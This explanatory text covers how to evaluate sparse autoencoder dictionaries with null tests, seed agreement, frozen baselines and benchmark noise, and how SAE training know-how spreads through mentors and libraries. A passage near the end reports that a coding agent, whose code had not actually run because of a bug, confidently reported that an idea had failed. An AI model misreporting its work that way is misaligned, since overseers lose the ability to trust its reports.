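A large dictionary will contain some latents that look meaningful even if training achieved little. To measure how many, researchers use a *null test*. They run the same evaluation on the trained dictionary and on one that could not have learned the model's features, and count only the difference in score as evidence that training worked.

Suppose a concept shifts a model's activations by a vector of length 10, and everything else varies with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,304 dimensions. A classifier that projects activations onto this vector is right almost every time. A typical random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with the vector, so it separates the two classes by only 0.2 standard deviations and is right 54% of the time. But the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 and is right 67% of the time, even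 on examples not used to select it. If the best latent in a trained dictionary of the same size scores 70%, training has improved accuracy by only three percentage points over random directions.

Researchers use several null tests and comparisons, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Extra cost | What a pass supports | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions and neurons | no training | The score depends on more than the number of units | Width alone explains the score |
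| Synthetic data | about 20 minutes per dictionary | The recipe can find features that are linear and sparse | It will probably do no better on a real model |
| A second seed | one more run | The data determine the latents | Individual latents are partly arbitrary |
| A randomised language model | one more run on new activations | The score depends on what the model learned | The score reflects the text or the scoring method |
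| Frozen baselines | three more runs | Learned directions and firing patterns matter for the score | The score can't show that training found features |
| A task with a tuned competitor | labelled data and days of work | The dictionary is useful for that task | A simpler method is enough |

### Synthetic data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active in each sample, with strengths around 1. The team trained four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the nested Matryoshka) with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the number of features in the data and the approximate number active per sample.

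In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 316,000 samples to 1 in 16. The measure of recovery was the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Design | Equal frequencies: variance explained | Equal frequencies: recovered | Unequal frequencies: variance explained | Unequal frequencies: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
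| TopK | – | 99.9% | 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | about 67% | 3 of 3,200 features | 71% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none | 71% | 7–9% |

In the unequal version, the designs recovered almost only the most common features. The 19% of features that fire more than once in 100 samples account for about 84% of all firings, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance without learning the rest.

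TopK's lead is harder to explain, because the number of active features varied between samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK should handle that better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They doubt that the advantage carries over to language models, where TopK did no better than the other designs against the frozen baselines described below.

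Active features also interfere with each other more in this test than in a typical language model. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features together shift the reading of any other feature by about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45, nearly half the strength of a real firing. In a language model with 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the shift is about 0.26. However, the synthetic features are independent of one another, which makes them easier to separate than correlated ones.

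*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic standard test. Its synthetic model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The model arranges 10,880 of its features into 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and siblings, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", cannot fire together. Other features are weakly correlated, and some are far more common than others. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100.

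No design came close to perfect recovery when each latent was scored by F1 as a detector for its best-matching feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the features. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

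*Matching pursuit* SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to fit whatever the previous ones left over. In the benchmark, they explained the most variance but recovered features badly. When the team packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance while recovery got worse, which suggests that they improved reconstruction by fitting accidental overlaps between features.

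Rankings on synthetic data also depend on training details. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine between true features and their closest latents. At an L0 of 20, TopK scored 0.644, JumpReLU 0.441, BatchTopK 0.322 and Matryoshka 0.309. Matryoshka came last in these tests but first in those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK. The two groups also used different settings and measures of recovery, so neither ranking establishes which design is best.

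Tests on synthetic features are most useful for rejecting a training recipe. The features are single directions by construction, which suits SAEs, so a recipe that fails is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence that a recipe will work, because real models may represent some concepts in other ways.

### Agreement between seeds

If a dictionary's latents reflect the language model, a second run with different random starting weights should find most of them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this across three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared in the second run.

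Latents come out in a different order each time a dictionary is trained, so the researcher has to match them before comparing dictionaries. One method pairs every latent with a unique partner to maximize total similarity. EleutherAI reports that this took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory for two dictionaries of 131,000 latents. EleutherAI counts a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its partner's, and finds that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents.

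Another method, which takes less compute, matches each latent to the closest one in the other dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods match nearly the same latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. They then compared decoder directions, with the same cutoff of 0.7, to measure how often each latent reappeared in the other 95 runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

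The team compared stable latents, found in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, found in at most 5%. Switching off some of the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, a number chosen to make up for their lower firing rate. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings more often (38.9% compared with 11.3% for stable latents) and phrases less often (4.1% compared with 32.0%).

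An unstable latent may still reflect real structure in the activations. Together, the unstable latents from one run covered much the same part of the activation space as those from another. Suppose a model represents days of the week in a plane. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane describe it equally well, so the two latents that represent it may point in different directions from run to run. A conclusion about the plane could then be sound even though a conclusion about either latent would depend on the seed.

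Stability across runs doesn't prove that a latent is correct either. If the L0 is too low or the dictionary too narrow, the training loss rewards merging correlated features in every run, as in the earlier hospital example.

The two studies differ in SAE width, model and the place where the SAE reads, so any of these may explain the gap between 75% and 30%. When a dictionary reads from or writes to an MLP block, as transcoders do, many of the matches may be copies of the model's own neurons. Rare latents can also make a dictionary look less stable than it is in use, so a report should give both the share of latents that reappear and their share of all firings.

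### Dictionaries trained on random models

A stricter null test changes the language model instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, replaced a model's trained weights with random numbers, ran ordinary text through it and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Although such a model has learned nothing about language, the latents got auto-interpretation scores similar to those from trained models, and the reconstruction scores were broadly similar too. This held in many settings across a wide range of Pythia model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

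Even in a model with random weights, each token has its own embedding, which the residual stream carries to later layers. An SAE can therefore find latents that fire on a single token, and these tend to get high auto-interpretation scores. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but thought the auto-interpretation method partly explained them.

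The paper's later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, is a narrower and safer conclusion. The average scores didn't separate the two kinds of model, but the latents may still differ. A researcher can check by counting how many different tokens each latent fires on, then comparing scores only for latents that fire on many. If these also score equally well on a random model, the scoring method needs replacing.

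### Frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at random values. The encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay at random values. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
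- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

The team trained on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. Each run took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card. The table shows BatchTopK results at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The probing columns give the accuracy of sparse probes that use only the best one or five latents. Causal editing uses the RAVEL benchmark, which tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers to other questions about Paris.

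| Model and layer | Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Llama, 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
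| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 on auto-interpretation and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88, based on 200 latents each. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. Results were similar for JumpReLU and for layer 19 of Gemma.

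The claim in the paper's abstract that the baselines "match" trained SAEs overstates the results. The abstract's figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline did well on all of them. At layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE on probing but was poor at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder edited well but was the worst of the three baselines on five-latent probing. In the paper's own tests, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With three seeds per comparison, these tests could easily miss a real difference.

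The editing scores need a baseline too. RAVEL averages two rates: how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing scores about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The Llama scores range from 0.49 to 0.53, so even the fully trained SAE hardly changed the facts it was supposed to. The same is true at layer 19 of Gemma, where the fully trained SAE scored 0.512. Only layer 12 provides a useful comparison, and there the soft-frozen decoder did as well as full training.

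### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

One objection to the soft-frozen baseline is that its decoder can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, and the component added by training has a length of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, while unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when latents fire, which is all that probing and auto-interpretation depend on.

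The paper includes a test of stricter limits, again with BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma. The second column gives the largest possible length of the learned part.

| Minimum cosine | Learned part | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (fully trained) | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
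| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

When the directions were frozen at the same kind of random start, variance explained was only 0.430. Letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees, as in the last row, raised it to 0.691. Small movements therefore account for much of what the decoder learns, which supports the objection. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting within the permitted distance of a given feature. That rules out a close match between one latent and one feature, but not partial alignment.

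The fully trained SAEs may also have needed more training. After 10% of one JumpReLU run, variance explained had reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86, but many decoder directions still had a cosine similarity near 0.8 with their starting points. Gao and colleagues needed up to about 16 times as many tokens to converge, even at smaller widths. Longer training might widen the gap between the SAEs and the baselines.

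Seed agreement separates these baselines from a trained dictionary much more clearly than the benchmarks do. Two frozen decoders with different seeds share no directions except by chance. Two soft-frozen latents that are both rotated as far as allowed towards the same feature have a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual cutoff of 0.7. A dictionary in which 30% or 75% of latents reappear across seeds has therefore learned something that these baselines can't.

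Even with this objection, a high score on one-latent probing or auto-interpretation is weak evidence that the decoder directions match the model's features. The frozen decoder can't learn any directions, yet it achieved 87% of the trained SAE's gain over random guessing on one-latent probing: (0.692 − 0.5)/(0.721 − 0.5). The paper describes itself as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

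### SAEBench and its noise

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, running each five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE and changing only the benchmark's random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation across runs, two scores from single runs must differ by about 3.93*s* for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

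| Measure | What it tests | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | detecting a concept, with 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | the same, with 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretation | predicting firings from a description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | changing one fact and not others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | removing a bias from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
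| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | damaging one classifier and not others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov's trained SAE and frozen decoder differ by 0.029 on one-latent probing, which is less than the 0.035 in the first row. Rerunning the comparison with the 113-dataset version could show whether the 0.029 difference is real.

Rerunning a benchmark on the same SAE misses the variation between training seeds. RAVEL scores had a standard deviation of 0.001 when Chanin reran the benchmark on one SAE, but 0.049 across Korznikov's three training seeds. Comparing recipes therefore requires more than one SAE per recipe, even if the benchmark is highly repeatable.

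Chanin also scored snapshots of SAEs taken during training. With 500 latents removed, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell during training, so a partly trained SAE scored higher than a finished one. He recommends dropping both measures. He also compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, trained with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants larger than chance would explain. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are RAVEL and the 113-dataset probing test with one latent and with five. On several other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

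Rankings of very different designs are more trustworthy. When Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs at two values of *k*, the measures broadly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with only 0.08 for the similar SAEs. A small improvement in one SAEBench score from one run is hardly any evidence that a new design is better.

### Probing and steering against simpler methods

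A dictionary can beat every random baseline and still be worse than an older method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compares classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary ones, such as logistic regression on raw activations. The comparison includes tasks with few examples or wrong labels, where latents that already represent concepts might have helped. The SAE-based classifiers did better on some individual datasets but had no consistent advantage.

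We would expect logistic regression on activations to outperform a classifier on latents if the labels already specify the concept, because it can use every dimension of the activation and choose the best direction for the task. The classifier on latents can use only the information the SAE kept, and the SAE's training objective splits that information among latents without regard to the task. SynthSAEBench reproduces the gap on data where the features are known, so flawed labels or nonlinear features are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

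Steering gave a similar result. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering Gemma 2 models and for detecting concepts in them. Prompting was best for steering, a simple difference between average activations was among the best methods for detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either. This result is contested, and *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page, mentions a reply titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. SAEs may also score poorly at steering because the latent or the steering strength was badly chosen.

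In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results. The team had tried to use SAE latents to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, but ordinary linear probes generalised better to new kinds of prompt. The team said it would give SAE research a lower priority, though Google still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

In all three cases, the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted and could collect examples of it. A linear probe is the sensible first choice for such problems, and it takes minutes to train. The results are much less informative about problems in which nobody has yet named the concept.

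### Where dictionaries have helped

An SAE needs no labels, so it can suggest concepts that the researcher did not think of. The researcher finds latents that fire more often in one class of texts than another and reads their descriptions to generate hypotheses. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Movva and colleagues did this for news headlines and restaurant reviews. A latent for "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted more engagement with news, and one for food-safety problems predicted lower restaurant ratings. The researcher can test such a hypothesis without the SAE by having people or another model label new texts, so it doesn't matter much whether the latent is a true feature of the language model.

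Dugan and colleagues used the same idea to detect AI-generated text. They fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs for four layers of Gemma-2-2b on example texts, discarded every latent whose description poorly predicted when it fired, and trained a logistic regression on the rest. Anyone who disputes a decision can see which described patterns contributed to it. The table compares this classifier with a fully fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b and a classifier based on about 930 linguistic features. The last two columns give the share of AI texts caught when 5% of human texts are wrongly flagged.

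| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | Caught, new sources | Caught, RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b | 98.0 | 75.2 | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Linguistic features | 77.9 | 72.0 | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Described SAE latents | 91.0 | 92.2 | 89.2% | 84.4% |

The classifier on latents was somewhat less accurate than the fine-tuned model on familiar text but much better on new sources. This improvement may not come from the SAE, because the classifier uses latents from an unmodified Gemma, while the fine-tuned model's weights had been adjusted to fit the training data. When the team trained SAEs on the fine-tuned model instead, the share caught on new sources fell to 49.1%. The main comparison doesn't include a logistic regression on the unmodified model's raw activations, which would show how much the SAE adds. The clearest benefit of using latents is that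 people can see what the classifier bases its decisions on.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) includes a null test. It compares how well single SAE latents, random directions and neurons detect known attributes of a clinical trial from its description.

| Units | Mean F1 | Attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.399 | 58 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 19 |
| Neurons | 0.137 | 5 |

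The difference between latents and random directions is far larger than chance would produce. But when the units were used to predict whether a trial would be completed, the latents were only 1.8 points more accurate than random directions (95% interval −1.2 to +4.9) and 7.9 points more accurate than neurons. The random directions together carried about as much predictive information as the latents, but a person could correctly name far fewer of them, and being able to name units is what matters for exploring unfamiliar data.

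### A minimum report for a new dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and comparing them measure by measure instead of announcing a single pass or fail. A reader can reasonably ask for the following:

1. **The basic facts.** The model, layer and site, the number of live latents, the training tokens, the measured L0, and the reconstruction scores with the raw losses behind them.
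2. **A null score beside every score.** At least random directions of the same width and a frozen decoder. For an editing test, add the score of an edit that does nothing. If the random directions follow the covariance of real activations, the report should say so, because they then contain some information about the model.
3. **Three training seeds per recipe.** Every score should come with the spread between seeds.
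4. **Seed agreement.** The share of latents that reappear in a second run, their share of all firings, and the similarity cutoff.
5. **A random sample of latents.** Fifty latents chosen at random, with examples from every level of firing strength. If the report also shows selected latents, it should state how many the researchers searched through to find them.
6. **A synthetic test, for a new design.** The share of known features recovered, along with the F1 of logistic regression on the same data.
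7. **A tuned competitor, for any claim of usefulness.** A linear probe on the same activations for detection, and prompting for steering, both tested on data from a new source.

The first five items apply to every dictionary. For a dictionary the size of Korznikov's Gemma SAEs, they require about five more training runs, covering two extra seeds of the dictionary and three seeds of the frozen-decoder baseline. At 12 hours each, these runs take two and a half days on one graphics card. Someone who only wants to use a released dictionary can skip the training and run the random-direction comparison on their own task in an afternoon.

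## How the craft is learned and how much of it is written down

Training a sparse dictionary takes dozens of small choices, from the norm filter to the final L0. One claim is that people learn to make these choices mainly by apprenticeship, working with someone who has already trained many dictionaries. This claim combines three situations, and a mentor is more necessary in some than in others.

| Situation | Example | How to learn it alone |
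|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published it | The Qwen Team's cutoff for filtering large activations | Run the experiment or ask the team |
| It is public but scattered | Llama Scope's practice of starting with a high *k* and lowering it | Search papers, posts and code |
| It is hard to put into words | Sensing that a good result looks suspicious | Practise on many runs, including failed ones |

### Tacit knowledge and the laser builders

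*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people have but can't fully state. Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958).

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge passes between laboratories by following seven in Britain that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Articles about the laser existed, but nobody he spoke to had made one work from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins added that advice from a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself was not enough either.

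Often nobody had thought to mention the missing detail. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of a circuit diagram, which doesn't show how long the wires should be. People who worked from the diagram put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw that a metal frame held the capacitor close to the electrode.

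Written instructions could also mislead. One laboratory described the shape of its laser's electrodes with equations, which suggested that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Two others built working lasers, one by filing the electrodes roughly to shape and the other by using aluminium banister rail.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge broadly, as anything scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or do not, set out in words, formulas or diagrams. It includes tricks that people conceal, details they don't know are important, and things they can only demonstrate. His example is a Glasgow group that could not reproduce a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings until 1999, after a Russian colleague had worked in its laboratory. Its members felt they had mainly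 learned patience from him. They used to accept a result after a morning of similar readings, but he kept making tiny adjustments for days.

Sparse dictionaries have similar cases. For example, a bug in Anthropic's implementation of ghost gradients improved the training loss before anyone noticed it, so an outsider who carefully followed the written description would have got a worse result.

Collins describes a group that built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. But an SAE is software, so a newcomer can copy a working training program exactly, including details that its author never noticed.

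It is also much harder to tell whether an SAE works than whether the laser did, since the laser's beam could make a wall smoke. Collins contrasts the laser with early gravitational-wave detectors, where physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything. SAEs are more like the detectors, because a dictionary can score well on the standard measures without matching the model's features. A mentor may therefore pass on habits that nobody has shown to be right.

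### Evidence that people learn from each other

In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Conmy listed five tricks and marked one, learning-rate warmup after resampling, as "Not in Anthropic's paper!" He noted that another researcher, Sam Marks, had added the same trick to his own code at about the same time. Conmy said he was "publishing the blog post messily rather than not at all". One reader replied that advice with detailed results and code was about ten times more useful than the usual reports of such insights.

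Anthropic's team also shares much of its advice informally. Conerly and colleagues compared their January 2025 recipe to remarks at a lab meeting, and they hadn't tested each choice extensively. Anthropic's June 2026 update opens with the same comparison. Outsiders can now read such remarks, but they can't ask which choices the speaker would defend, as people at a meeting could.

In a guide for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls a good mentor "a major accelerator" and says he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. He supervises researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research, and reports that people new to the field often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. A mentor can also tell a beginner which papers to distrust. Nanda warns that many are misleading or false,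 probably including at least one of his own recent ones.

This is weak evidence about SAE training in particular. Nanda chooses his MATS researchers from applicants, has no comparison group, and uses the guide to recruit for the programme. Most of the benefits he describes, such as knowing when to abandon a project, apply to research in general. He also considers mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback.

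Even specialists miss things that others in the field know. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post from March 2026, one of the creators of SynthSAEBench describes using a coding agent to improve SAEs on that benchmark. The agent adapted LISTA, a sparse-coding method from 2010 that the author had never heard of. A commenter replied that old dictionary-learning algorithms were "in the water supply in 2024" and linked to two examples. The author had also not known that Llama Scope lowered *k* during training.

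These gaps suggest that what people know depends partly on whom they talk to. But both methods were already written down, and the agent found LISTA by searching papers, without advice from anyone who had used it. Scattered knowledge is therefore a weaker argument for apprenticeship than it was in 2023. A beginner still has to know what to look for. For example, Nanda's own warning to leave out the first token is in a footnote to an exercise on steering.

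### Why so much stays unwritten

Trying a trick is far cheaper than showing that it works. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* reports training six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on Gemma-2-2B for about $1.20 in total. The Claude post estimates that properly evaluating one change of architecture on language models can easily cost more than $1,000. The benchmarks are noisy, so the comparison needs several seeds and several values of L0. As a result, many people can form hunches about settings that few can afford to test well enough to publish.

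Researchers also get little credit for small or negative results. Google DeepMind published some of its SAE experiments as short notes because they "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". Anthropic's team said in its February 2024 update that it would probably never write papers about some of its findings. That update includes the failed tanh penalty experiment described earlier. Someone who repeated the experiment without reading the update might have accepted the good scores and missed how hard the latents were to interpret.

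Recipes also go out of date quickly, and one in a conference paper can do so before the paper appears. The February 2024 update now carries warnings that the team's views on ghost gradients, one of Adam's settings and pruning had changed by March. An older copy of SAELens's training guide gives a ReLU with an L1 penalty as the default, while a newer copy describes BatchTopK as state of the art. Version 6 of SAELens changed the training code enough to need a migration guide.

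Secrecy seems to be a smaller cause. Some of Collins's laser builders answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Draye and colleagues note that companies such as Anthropic do not release their software for training cross-layer transcoders, but Anthropic has published many of its formulas and settings.

### Reading a histogram with a supervisor

Some faults appear only in plots, and it takes experience to know which plot to look at. Suppose a student has trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents. She tells her supervisor that L0 is 100, FVU is 0.20, and only 2% of latents are dead over a window of 10 million tokens. A week earlier, 30% were dead, and she has since added a loss that pushes silent latents towards firing.

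He asks whether FVU improved when all those latents started firing again. She checks, and it has not changed. He then asks for a histogram of firing frequencies on a logarithmic scale, which shows three separate groups.

| Group | Latents | Average firing rate | Share of the L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4,500 | once in 2 million tokens | 0.002 |
| Middle | about 11,500 | 0.6% of tokens | 70 |
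| Right | 60 | 50% of tokens | 30 |

The student argues that the latents on the left can't be dead, because they fire. The supervisor points out that a latent at that rate fires about five times in the window, so it isn't counted as dead but contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction. He suspects that the new loss has pushed these latents just over their thresholds. He suggests reading the texts on which twenty of them fire, then repeating the run with a tenth of the coefficient. If the texts have nothing in common and most of the group stops firing again, the loss was keeping the latents from being counted as dead without making them useful.

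He tells her to compare the decoder directions for the group on the right with the average activation, in case centring the data would help. When she asks why he thought to check FVU, he says he once lost two weeks to a run that looked just as good.

A textbook could list every check in this conversation, but what made him doubt a good number before he had seen a plot is harder to write down. It is useful to know that a falling dead count is suspect if the error stays the same, but the next fault will look different. Collins uses the term *ostensive* for knowledge that people can convey only by pointing or demonstrating. A public collection of histograms from runs with known faults could teach some of it by letting learners compare their own plots with labelled failures.

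### Libraries and courses as substitutes

One way for a craft to become routine, according to Collins, is for someone to package it so that users no longer need the skill. Much of basic SAE training has reached this point:

- SAELens trains BatchTopK dictionaries with a default *k* of 100.
- *dictionary_learning*, the library that Karvonen recommends, has eight tested SAE designs and reproducible baselines for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Its authors have also released some trained dictionaries with checkpoints from during training, according to the description on Ecosyste.ms.
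- Sparsify, from EleutherAI, can train SAEs on a chosen model with a single command.
- OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs* describes an automatic search for the starting scale of the weights, a choice that its authors consider often crucial.
- CLT-Forge handles training, automatic descriptions and attribution graphs for cross-layer transcoders.

CLT-Forge is the best counterexample to the laser story. Draye and colleagues followed Anthropic's published recommendations for initialisation and training, and report results in line with those of closed-source transcoders. They don't say whether anyone with experience advised them, so they may not have relied on written instructions alone, as the laser builders who failed did. But other people can now run their code.

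Defaults save beginners from many mistakes, but they also make choices easy to overlook. On the layers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, known concepts were easiest to detect at an L0 of about 200, but a user who always leaves *k* at 100 has no reason to discover this.

There are also instructions for coding agents. Orchestra Research's *Saelens* is a file that an agent called Hermes loads before it works with SAEs. A similar file on Smithery, a website that hosts such instructions, gives rule-of-thumb targets: an L0 of 50 to 200, 80% to 95% of the loss recovered, fewer than 5% dead latents and more than 90% of variance explained.

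A poor dictionary can meet all four, because a dominant direction can inflate explained variance and a zero-ablation baseline can inflate loss recovered. The file also recommends ghost gradients, which Anthropic stopped recommending in March 2024. Collins's middle man similarly passed on advice without the experience needed to correct it.

In the Claude experiment, an agent given written instructions and a clear score to improve raised the average F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. With occasional hints, it reached 0.97 within another day, about the same as a classifier trained with labels. The author had supplied some of the ideas, and the agent had found others in his code. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but the agent confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the mistake only after the author told it to check whether the code was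 running. The LISTA change has so far seemed to break SAEs on language models when used at the strength that worked best on the benchmark.

Practitioners' notes have a similar limit. Stevens collects advice from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on one page, but says he has never used the auxiliary losses for dead latents. His sample code for BatchTopK is meant to skip batches with no positive values, but it checks whether the number of positive values is at least zero, which is always true. The bug rarely matters in practice, but it is a reason to test borrowed code.

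Nanda lists SAEs among the essential techniques but says that beginners only need to write code that uses one, not code that trains one. He recommends ARENA, a free course of coding exercises, for learning the basics. He also thinks that research on small improvements to SAEs is a fad that is ending. Apprenticeship probably matters more for people who train large cross-layer transcoders, because few can afford to practise on eight H100s and the software is newer.

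### What a survey could measure

No published survey appears to cover how people learned to train SAEs or transcoders, so the case for apprenticeship rests on testimony and an analogy with laser builders.

A survey would only partly settle the matter. Collins argues that people can't reliably name the sources of their tacit knowledge, and he quotes a physicist who said that people forget within six months who gave them an idea. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give two groups of programmers the same libraries and notes, and have one group also meet weekly with an experienced trainer. They would then give everyone a training program with ten planted faults and count how many each person found.

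Collins also suggests that papers could easily be improved by reporting how many attempts a result took. An SAE paper might state that the team made 40 pilot runs, of which 9 diverged and 12 left more than a third of latents dead. A beginner whose third run has failed would then know that failed runs are normal.

### A self-study sequence

This sequence is for someone who knows Python and basic machine learning. Nanda suggests at most a month of full-time work on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each. Anyone who only needs released dictionaries can skip steps 3 to 5.

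1. **Build a small transformer.** Follow the ARENA exercises and load GPT-2's public weights. *Check:* on the same text, the loss matches that of a standard implementation to three decimal places.
2. **Use a released SAE.** With SAELens, load a dictionary for GPT-2 small that reads the residual stream just before block 8. *Check:* ten latents fire on the texts that Neuronpedia shows for them, at the same strengths. Then feed the SAE activations from just before block 9 and note how much FVU rises, to learn what a wrong hook point looks like.
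3. **Train on synthetic data.** Generate activations from 50 known features. *Check:* at the correct L0, nearly every feature has a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Halve the L0 and confirm that latents start to mix features.
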